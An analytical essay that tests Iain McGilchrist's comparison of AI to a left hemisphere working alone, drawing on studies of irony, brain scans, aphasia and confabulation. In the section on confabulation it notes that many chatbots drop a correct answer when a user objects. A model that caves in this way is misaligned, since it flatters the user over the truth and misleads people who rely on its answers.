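Stephen Wolfram disagrees with McGilchrist at a more basic level. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple are computationally equivalent. If he is right, the brain is not special as a computer. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul* (2026), McGilchrist argued in his May conversation with Wolfram that consciousness is grounded in embodiment, receptivity and participation. He would presumably regard even a complete computational description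 of the world as only a very good map. Results about AI are unlikely to settle this disagreement. Wolfram would have to show that nothing is missing from the description, and McGilchrist would have to say what is missing without simply pointing to consciousness, whose nature is in dispute.

Wolfram's account leaves some room for human concerns, however, because computation alone does not decide which theorems are worth having. He told Masters of Automation that people have published perhaps four million of the infinitely many possible theorems, and called these a "humanized slice" of the whole.

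### Experience everywhere except in machines

McGilchrist's metaphysics makes his position harder to defend. He told Rutt, in *EP 333 Worldviews*, that everything in the cosmos experiences in some form, a view he shares with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. He thinks matter is a phase of consciousness, much as ice is a phase of water, because nobody has come close to explaining how consciousness could arise from matter that had nothing to do with it. But a computer is matter too, so it seems odd to insist that it has no experience if quartz and seawater have some kind of experience.

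He can answer this in two ways. First, he does not think the experiences of parts add up to an experience of the whole. In the interview with Rutt, he said that what goes on in a whole person is not the sum of what goes on in the cells, and that the things that truly exist are wholes, which are more than their parts put together. So the silicon in a chip might have some faint experience while the language model running on it has none, just as a heap of sand need not have a mind even if every grain has a faint one.

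This is consistent, but he then has to say which things are true wholes. Speaking again with Rutt, he mainly argues that a machine's parts are clearly defined, while an organism's parts keep altering one another, so that nobody could predict an organism even in principle. His description of machines fits a clock well, but it less obviously fits a language model, whose training sets billions of numbers that affect one another in ways its engineers did not plan and still only partly understand.

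Watson made a better case for him on the podcast. He said that in an ordinary machine, what happens at one scale has little to do with what happens at smaller scales, so a cog works the same in brass or steel and there is no point in looking inside it. In a living body, the levels connect all the way down to the molecules. He thinks AI systems have more depth than a clock, but that the connections stop after a few layers. This at least gives a reason why a body might be a whole and a computer might not, though someone would still have to argue that experience depends on such connections.

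McGilchrist's other defence is to separate experience from values. He told Levin and Watson that he doesn't think a lump of rock can value anything, and that life did not bring consciousness into the world but greatly increased responsiveness, above all to goodness, beauty and truth. A computer could then, like the rock, have some dim sort of experience without anything mattering to it. This defence seems more promising, but it means he should say that machines lack the right kind of experience, rather than that they have none.

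Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, avoids this difficulty. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues, without relying on the hemispheres, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. He grants that AI systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, and treats whether they could be conscious as a separate question. McGilchrist won't separate the two, because he thinks intelligence without understanding is not intelligence. Seth's approach has the advantage that an impressive new AI system doesn't count against it.

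### The vanilla milkshake

McGilchrist's claim that ChatGPT returns a mishmash of accepted opinion can be tested by examining its output. He said at the Royal Institution that when someone asks it a question, it does "a trolley dash around the internet and comes back with a vanilla milkshake". He said that its makers had programmed it to favour consensus, and that if AI becomes people's source of knowledge, "all freshness of thought" will disappear from the world.

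This description of how ChatGPT works is only roughly right. ChatGPT can search the internet, but a language model can also answer from its training alone, and nobody has to write a rule telling it to agree with the majority. Training on text does pull a model towards what people usually write, and further training that rewards answers people rate highly may make it blander.

Research on AI-assisted writing gives him some support. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had people write argumentative essays with a basic language model, with one that had been through this further training, or with no help. Essays by different people became more alike with the further-trained model but not with the basic one. The added similarity came from the model's text, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.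 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, gave ideas from a language model to some writers of very short stories. Readers judged those stories more creative on average, but the stories also resembled one another more. The models in both studies are now old, but the findings are close to what McGilchrist feared. One complication is that each writer had reason to be pleased with the help.

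The trend in mathematics has been the opposite. *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), by Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name. Language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds on the highest-scoring versions. Among other things, the researchers used it to look for faster ways to multiply two square grids of numbers, which computers do constantly.

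The schoolbook method takes eight multiplications for two-by-two grids. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Cutting four-by-four grids into quarters and using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for four-by-four grids of complex numbers (numbers that may include the square root of −1), and people can reuse it in the same way. The researchers call it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting in 56 years.

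The saving is small, and people wrote the test used to separate good methods from bad ones. But the system could not have found this method by blending accepted opinion, because nobody had a similar method for it to copy.

This is enough to refute the claim that AI can only repeat the consensus. It is also hard to reconcile with McGilchrist's remark in the Boyle Lecture about AI carrying out known procedures, since nobody knew this procedure before. He might answer that the system only tried variations until one passed the test, without the kind of insight he associates with the right hemisphere. If so, some discoveries do not need that kind of insight.

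This doesn't contradict the studies of writing. A system can try strange methods of multiplying until one passes a test that doesn't depend on whether anybody likes it, but the only test of an essay is whether readers like it. McGilchrist's milkshake may therefore still be a fair description of what many people get when they ask a chatbot for its view of a novel or an election.

AlphaEvolve also does not affect McGilchrist's main argument. Finding a new method is some evidence of functional understanding, and the evidence would be stronger if the system could also explain why the method works and use the idea elsewhere. But McGilchrist can still say that the system had no experiential understanding of why the question mattered. People had tried for decades to improve on Strassen's method because they wanted to know whether anyone could, and a correct method is not evidence that the machine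 wanted anything.

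## Whether language models fit the left-hemisphere description

In McGilchrist's account, the left hemisphere is explicit, follows rules and ignores context. This describes the AI of the 1980s very well. Engineers built expert systems, programs meant to imitate specialists, by writing down rules one by one, for instance that a fever with a stiff neck may mean meningitis. Anyone could read the rules, and the programs were little use in cases nobody had foreseen. A language model learns patterns that nobody writes down, and many are as hard to put into words as a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds wrong. The obvious objection to the comparison is therefore that it suits expert systems better than the language models people now argue about.

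### How a language model reads the word "bank"

The objection is strongest on context. A language model cuts text into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. At this stage "bank" has the same list whether the sentence is about money or rivers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step that engineers call attention works out how relevant the earlier words are to "bank" and mixes some of their numbers into its list. (The name is a coincidence. This is arithmetic, not attention in McGilchrist's sense.)

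Suppose, with invented figures, that each list has only two numbers, the first for money and the second for water. "Bank" starts as (5, 5), "wages" is (9, 0) and "boat" is (0, 9). In "She paid her wages into the bank", a layer might keep 60% of "bank" and add 40% of "wages":

0.6 × (5, 5) + 0.4 × (9, 0) = (6.6, 3.0)

In "She tied the boat to the bank", the same sum with "boat" gives (3.0, 6.6). "Bank" now has a different list of numbers in each sentence, and later layers can push the two lists further apart. Real lists are much longer, and a single number in them rarely stands for one clear idea such as "money". *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (Watanabe, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes one fairly small model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. It can take in 131,072 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel, so its span is hard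 to call narrow.

Older software gave each word one fixed list of numbers, whatever the sentence. In *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2024) compared how well these fixed lists and lists that change with context predicted brain activity in people listening to a story. The lists that change with context predicted it better, so the difference matters beyond engineering.

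All this is still arithmetic, which follows rules, but that is a weak defense of McGilchrist, because the neurons of the right hemisphere follow the laws of chemistry and nobody calls them rule-bound for that reason. His defenders could better argue that context, for him, includes much that never gets into a text. A model given the message "Fine." may also have the previous fifty messages, but not the sound of the sender slamming a door. This is a real limit, though it depends on what people feed into the system, and it also applies to a person who receives the message in another city.

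McGilchrist's interviewer at Dakota Digital Academy asked whether the inner layers of neural networks might hold an implicit picture of the world, "a digital gestalt", that explains why they work so well. The interviewer still thought AI more likely to extend the left hemisphere than the right, but left the question open.

### Brosnahan's reply

Hugh Brosnahan's answer does not depend on how any particular AI works. He draws partly on Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Dreyfus argued that expertise rests on practical know-how, which people get from having bodies and living in a world, and that no set of rules could capture it. Brosnahan thinks hemisphere theory explains why Dreyfus was right. He says that what the right hemisphere contributes "cannot be modelled", because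 modelling the mind means making it explicit, and even the most subtle model is still a map.

Dreyfus was largely right about rules, but language models pose a problem for his argument because they do not work from written rules about language and have something that at least looks like know-how. This does not affect his argument about bodies. It does not affect Brosnahan's argument about maps either, because a list of 4,096 numbers is still a representation of a word.

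Brosnahan's argument is too hard to refute. If every model belongs with the left hemisphere because it is a model, then so does a weather forecast, and no discovery about language models could count against the comparison. The comparison then becomes a philosophical claim about representation, which may be true but gives no reason to expect AI to be literal-minded or overconfident rather than vague and timid.

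Yet Brosnahan makes claims about how AI behaves that could turn out to be wrong. He writes that machines "can infer patterns, but not significance", predicts delusion and confabulation, and treats the disappointment that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 as confirmation. The comparison is testable as long as its defenders keep to such claims and do not fall back on the definition when a test goes badly.

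### Metaphor, irony and jokes

If language models were like a left hemisphere working alone, they should do badly when people mean something other than what they say. Earlier models had some trouble with this. Yakura (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability Using a Psychiatric Screening Tool*, gave several models a test of metaphor and sarcasm that researchers had used to distinguish Asperger syndrome from similar conditions in children. Larger models understood metaphors better than smaller ones, but were no better at sarcasm.

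The newest results are much better. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Chinese. For some questions, the model reads a short invented scene and chooses what a speaker means, for example that "The kitchen is a bit warm" is a request to open a window. Others use dialogue from television comedies (*The Big Bang Theory* for English). The table gives the percentage of correct English answers for the best model and one of the smallest. Guessing would score 20 to 25%. A dash marks a task with no television version.

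| Task | Gemini-3.5-Flash, invented scenes | Gemini-3.5-Flash, TV dialogue | Llama-3.2-3B, invented scenes | Llama-3.2-3B, TV dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 98 | – | 45 | – |
| Indirect requests | 97 | – | 88 | – |
| Irony | 97 | 95 | 51 | 35 |
| Hints made by breaking a rule of conversation | 98 | 87 | 63 | 45 |
| Choosing the ending of a joke | 100 | 78 | 23 | 18 |

The small model did about as well as guessing on jokes, while Google's Gemini got every invented one right. Both are language models, so literal-mindedness cannot be inherent to all of them. Gemini's training data may have included some of the English scenes, because they come from an earlier published test. But Gemini also averaged 95% on the Chinese versions, which the researchers had newly adapted, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

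Some of the results favour McGilchrist. The models scored lower on real dialogue, where their mistakes were literal more often than the human participants' were. When the researchers told a model to think about what the speaker believed and intended before answering, a smaller share of its mistakes were literal, but when they told it simply to reason step by step, the share rose slightly. McGilchrist would probably not be surprised that explicit step-by-step reasoning did not help. The University of Amsterdam's *AI still struggles to get the joke* (2026) also reports that leading models often had trouble telling literal from figurative meaning in a test with more than 10,000 paraphrases of metaphorical sentences. The ability is uneven and depends a good deal on the test.

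Doctors give patients similar tasks. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) describes an Italian test for people who have lost communication skills, in which they choose a funny, a straightforward or an unrelated ending for each of seven short stories. Patients' scores on such tasks do not clearly show which hemisphere is damaged, so comparing them with models' scores would be weak evidence that models resemble patients with right-hemisphere damage.

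Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Hemispheric Contributions to Figurative Language Comprehension After Unilateral Brain Damage*, pooled 28 direct comparisons between patients with left-hemisphere damage and patients with right-hemisphere damage. The comparisons total 516 left-damaged and 476 right-damaged patients, counting people again for each additional test they took. Overall, the two groups did about equally well on figurative language (the difference was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.24). On novel metaphors, irony, humour and unfamiliar idioms, the right-damaged patients did slightly worse, as McGilchrist would predict, but the difference of 0.23 standard deviations could easily be chance (p = 0.086). If irony scores don't reliably identify people who have lost the use of the right hemisphere, a machine's score is poor evidence of whether it resembles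 them.

McGilchrist says AI cannot handle implied meaning, but the tests show that the best models now mostly can. The tests don't measure how a model attends to anything or whether it finds a joke funny.

### Language models and the left side of the brain

Brain scans allow a more direct comparison, and at first sight they support McGilchrist. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier used scans of 49 English speakers who had listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. They fed the same text to 28 language models and tried to predict the activity at each point in the brain from each model's internal numbers. They fitted the prediction formula on eight of the recording's nine parts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until each part had been the test.

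The smallest models predicted activity in the two hemispheres about equally well. Larger models predicted both better, but their predictions improved more for the left, and the gap in accuracy grew steadily with model size (the correlation was 0.89). This might suggest that language models become more like the left hemisphere as they improve.

In a second study, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier examined which skills emerge along with the left-right gap. They used ten snapshots of one model taken during its training. The gap appeared suddenly, after the model had trained on about ten billion tokens. At the same point, the model learned to prefer "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" to "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and began to write well-formed prose. Arithmetic, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning followed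 different timetables. They found much the same with two other models, and in French and Chinese.

What the models share with the left hemisphere, then, seems to be mainly grammar. This is not very surprising, since about 90% of healthy people rely more on the left hemisphere for language. It has little to do with whether a system grasps things as tools or loses sight of the whole. There is also a telling detail in the 2024 study. When the researchers used the brain activity of half the listeners to predict that of the other half, with no AI involved, the predictions again tended to be better on the left. By this test, human beings also resemble the left hemisphere. (This did not explain away the models' growing gap, which remained after the researchers allowed for it.)

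The 2024 study also challenges Brosnahan's claim that nobody can model the right hemisphere. In all seven language regions the researchers examined, the largest models predicted right-hemisphere activity better than the smallest ones did. He could fairly answer that predicting a hemisphere's blood flow is not the same as having its experience, but that applies equally to the left hemisphere.

### Comparisons with aphasia

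Aphasia is a loss of language after damage to the brain, usually to the left hemisphere. In one form, Wernicke's aphasia, people speak fluently and grammatically but often make no sense, and have trouble understanding others. Watanabe and colleagues at the University of Tokyo wondered whether language models, which can also be fluent and wrong, are internally similar to the brains of people with aphasia.

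The researchers used scans of people at rest to record which of nine large brain networks were active at each moment. They then worked out how long a brain tends to stay in one pattern of activity and how often it jumps to another. In people with Wernicke's aphasia and a related disorder, some jumps were much more common than others. The researchers then sorted the internal units of four language models into nine groups and ran the same analysis. The models' results were closer to those of the Wernicke's patients than to those of healthy people or people whose aphasia mainly affects speaking.

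This is an ingenious method, but the evidence is thin. The study had 306 participants without Wernicke's aphasia and only six with it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and one of the others was GPT-2, from 2019. The researchers also had to assume that a model producing text is comparable to a person resting in a scanner, and they warn that the errors may have different causes.

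The Tokyo study's result counts against McGilchrist's comparison. He compares AI to a left hemisphere that has lost the help of the right, so on his view models should resemble people with right-hemisphere damage. The study included no such group, and Wernicke's aphasia usually comes from damage to the left hemisphere.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, damaged a model that can name pictures by making random changes to its internal connections. They had it name the 175 drawings in a standard clinical test, about 37 million times in all, and compared its answers with those of 88 people with aphasia. For six of eight kinds of response, such as saying "dog" for "cat", the drawings that tended to produce it in patients also tended to produce it in the damaged model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two exceptions were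 saying a similar-sounding word, such as "mat" for "cat", and inventing an unrelated word. The researchers had predicted this, because the model has no stage for dealing with speech sounds.

The study is much larger and more careful than the Tokyo study, but it is about how people find words. It also suggests that a language model makes an aphasic patient's mistakes only after it has been damaged, which gives little reason to think of an undamaged model as a single hemisphere.

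### Confabulation and stubbornness

Writers in medical journals have compared AI's false answers to confabulation. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors, because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. They preferred "confabulation", linked it to damage in the right hemisphere, and suggested that a human who checks an AI's work acts as the right hemisphere. Their description of the left hemisphere cites McGilchrist's *The Matter with Things*, so the paper is not independent support for his view. It is also an opinion piece with no experiment.

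"Confabulation" does seem the better word, but it does not imply a problem in one side of the brain. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) note that doctors see it most in people with severe memory loss, as in dementia, which is not a disease of the right hemisphere. They think people and language models behave similarly when they confabulate, but for fundamentally different reasons. One of their examples is the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Both people and language models may confidently answer "two", although it was Noah, and the people who make this mistake have two working hemispheres.

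Computer scientists have also defined confabulation without mentioning the brain. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when nothing relevant has changed. For example, a model asked which protein a certain cancer drug targets may name the right variant one time and a wrong one the next. This differs from a patient's persistent claim that a paralysed arm is fine.

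In *AI's Touching Humility vs. Its Creators' Arrogant Hubris* (September 2025), a columnist at the online magazine Fair Observer recalled McGilchrist's remark that the left hemisphere pushes its belief further when somebody challenges it with evidence. In the columnist's experience, "AI typically does not have the delusional insistence" that this implies, and he saw a little of both hemispheres in it. A week later, in *The Right Hemisphere AI Forgot*, he was closer to McGilchrist, and suggested that AI hallucinates because it has no right hemisphere to correct it.

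His first observation seems right to me about many chatbots, but a chatbot can give way without being open to evidence. If it drops a correct answer because the user objects, it hasn't learned anything from the world. This fault is the opposite of the patient's, and hemisphere theory doesn't obviously predict it.

W. Keith Campbell had a similar experience. He compared talking to a chatbot with talking to "a really charming psychopath at a party", whose stories are fun but need checking. Campbell had read McGilchrist and cites him, so his account isn't independent support for the left-hemisphere comparison either. He also reports that a chatbot can discuss a problem from one theoretical perspective and switch to another as soon as he asks. McGilchrist would normally credit this ability to the right hemisphere, because he describes the left as narrowing down to a certainty and staying there.

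### What the brain theory adds

These mixed verdicts suggest a way to tell whether hemisphere theory adds anything to the argument about AI. If the theory is right, literal-mindedness, overconfidence, blindness to context and stubbornness occur together in people because they come from one way of attending. Someone who found two of these traits in a machine might then expect the rest. But a language model did not evolve with two hemispheres, so its traits need not occur together, and so far they don't seem to. The best models use context in a text well and usually recognise irony, yet they still invent facts, and many give up their opinions too readily.

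The theory's most useful contribution may be its evidence from patients with right-hemisphere damage, who can speak fluently and confidently with a poor grip on reality. Their cases are a caution for anyone impressed by a chatbot's prose. But Wernicke's aphasia, which results from damage to the left hemisphere, shows much the same thing, so the lesson does not depend on which hemisphere does what.

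Michael Hanby raises a more general doubt in *Sage Against the Machine*, his First Things review of Paul Kingsnorth's book *Against the Machine*. He worries that Kingsnorth's "hasty invocation" of McGilchrist could lead readers to think that neuroscience can settle philosophical and historical questions. That would make science the final authority on the truth about nature, a view that McGilchrist and Kingsnorth both oppose. Hanby directs this criticism at Kingsnorth and calls McGilchrist's own thesis subtle.

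McGilchrist's comparison between AI and the left hemisphere can make brain scans seem to prove his philosophy, though he does not claim they do. Even if neuroscientists showed beyond doubt that the left hemisphere deals in representations and the right in presence, whether a representation can amount to understanding and whether a machine could have anything more would still be philosophical questions. Neuroscience would not settle these questions for his critics either. If a language model predicted right-hemisphere activity perfectly, that would refute some of what he says about AI, but it would not show that the model understood the story.
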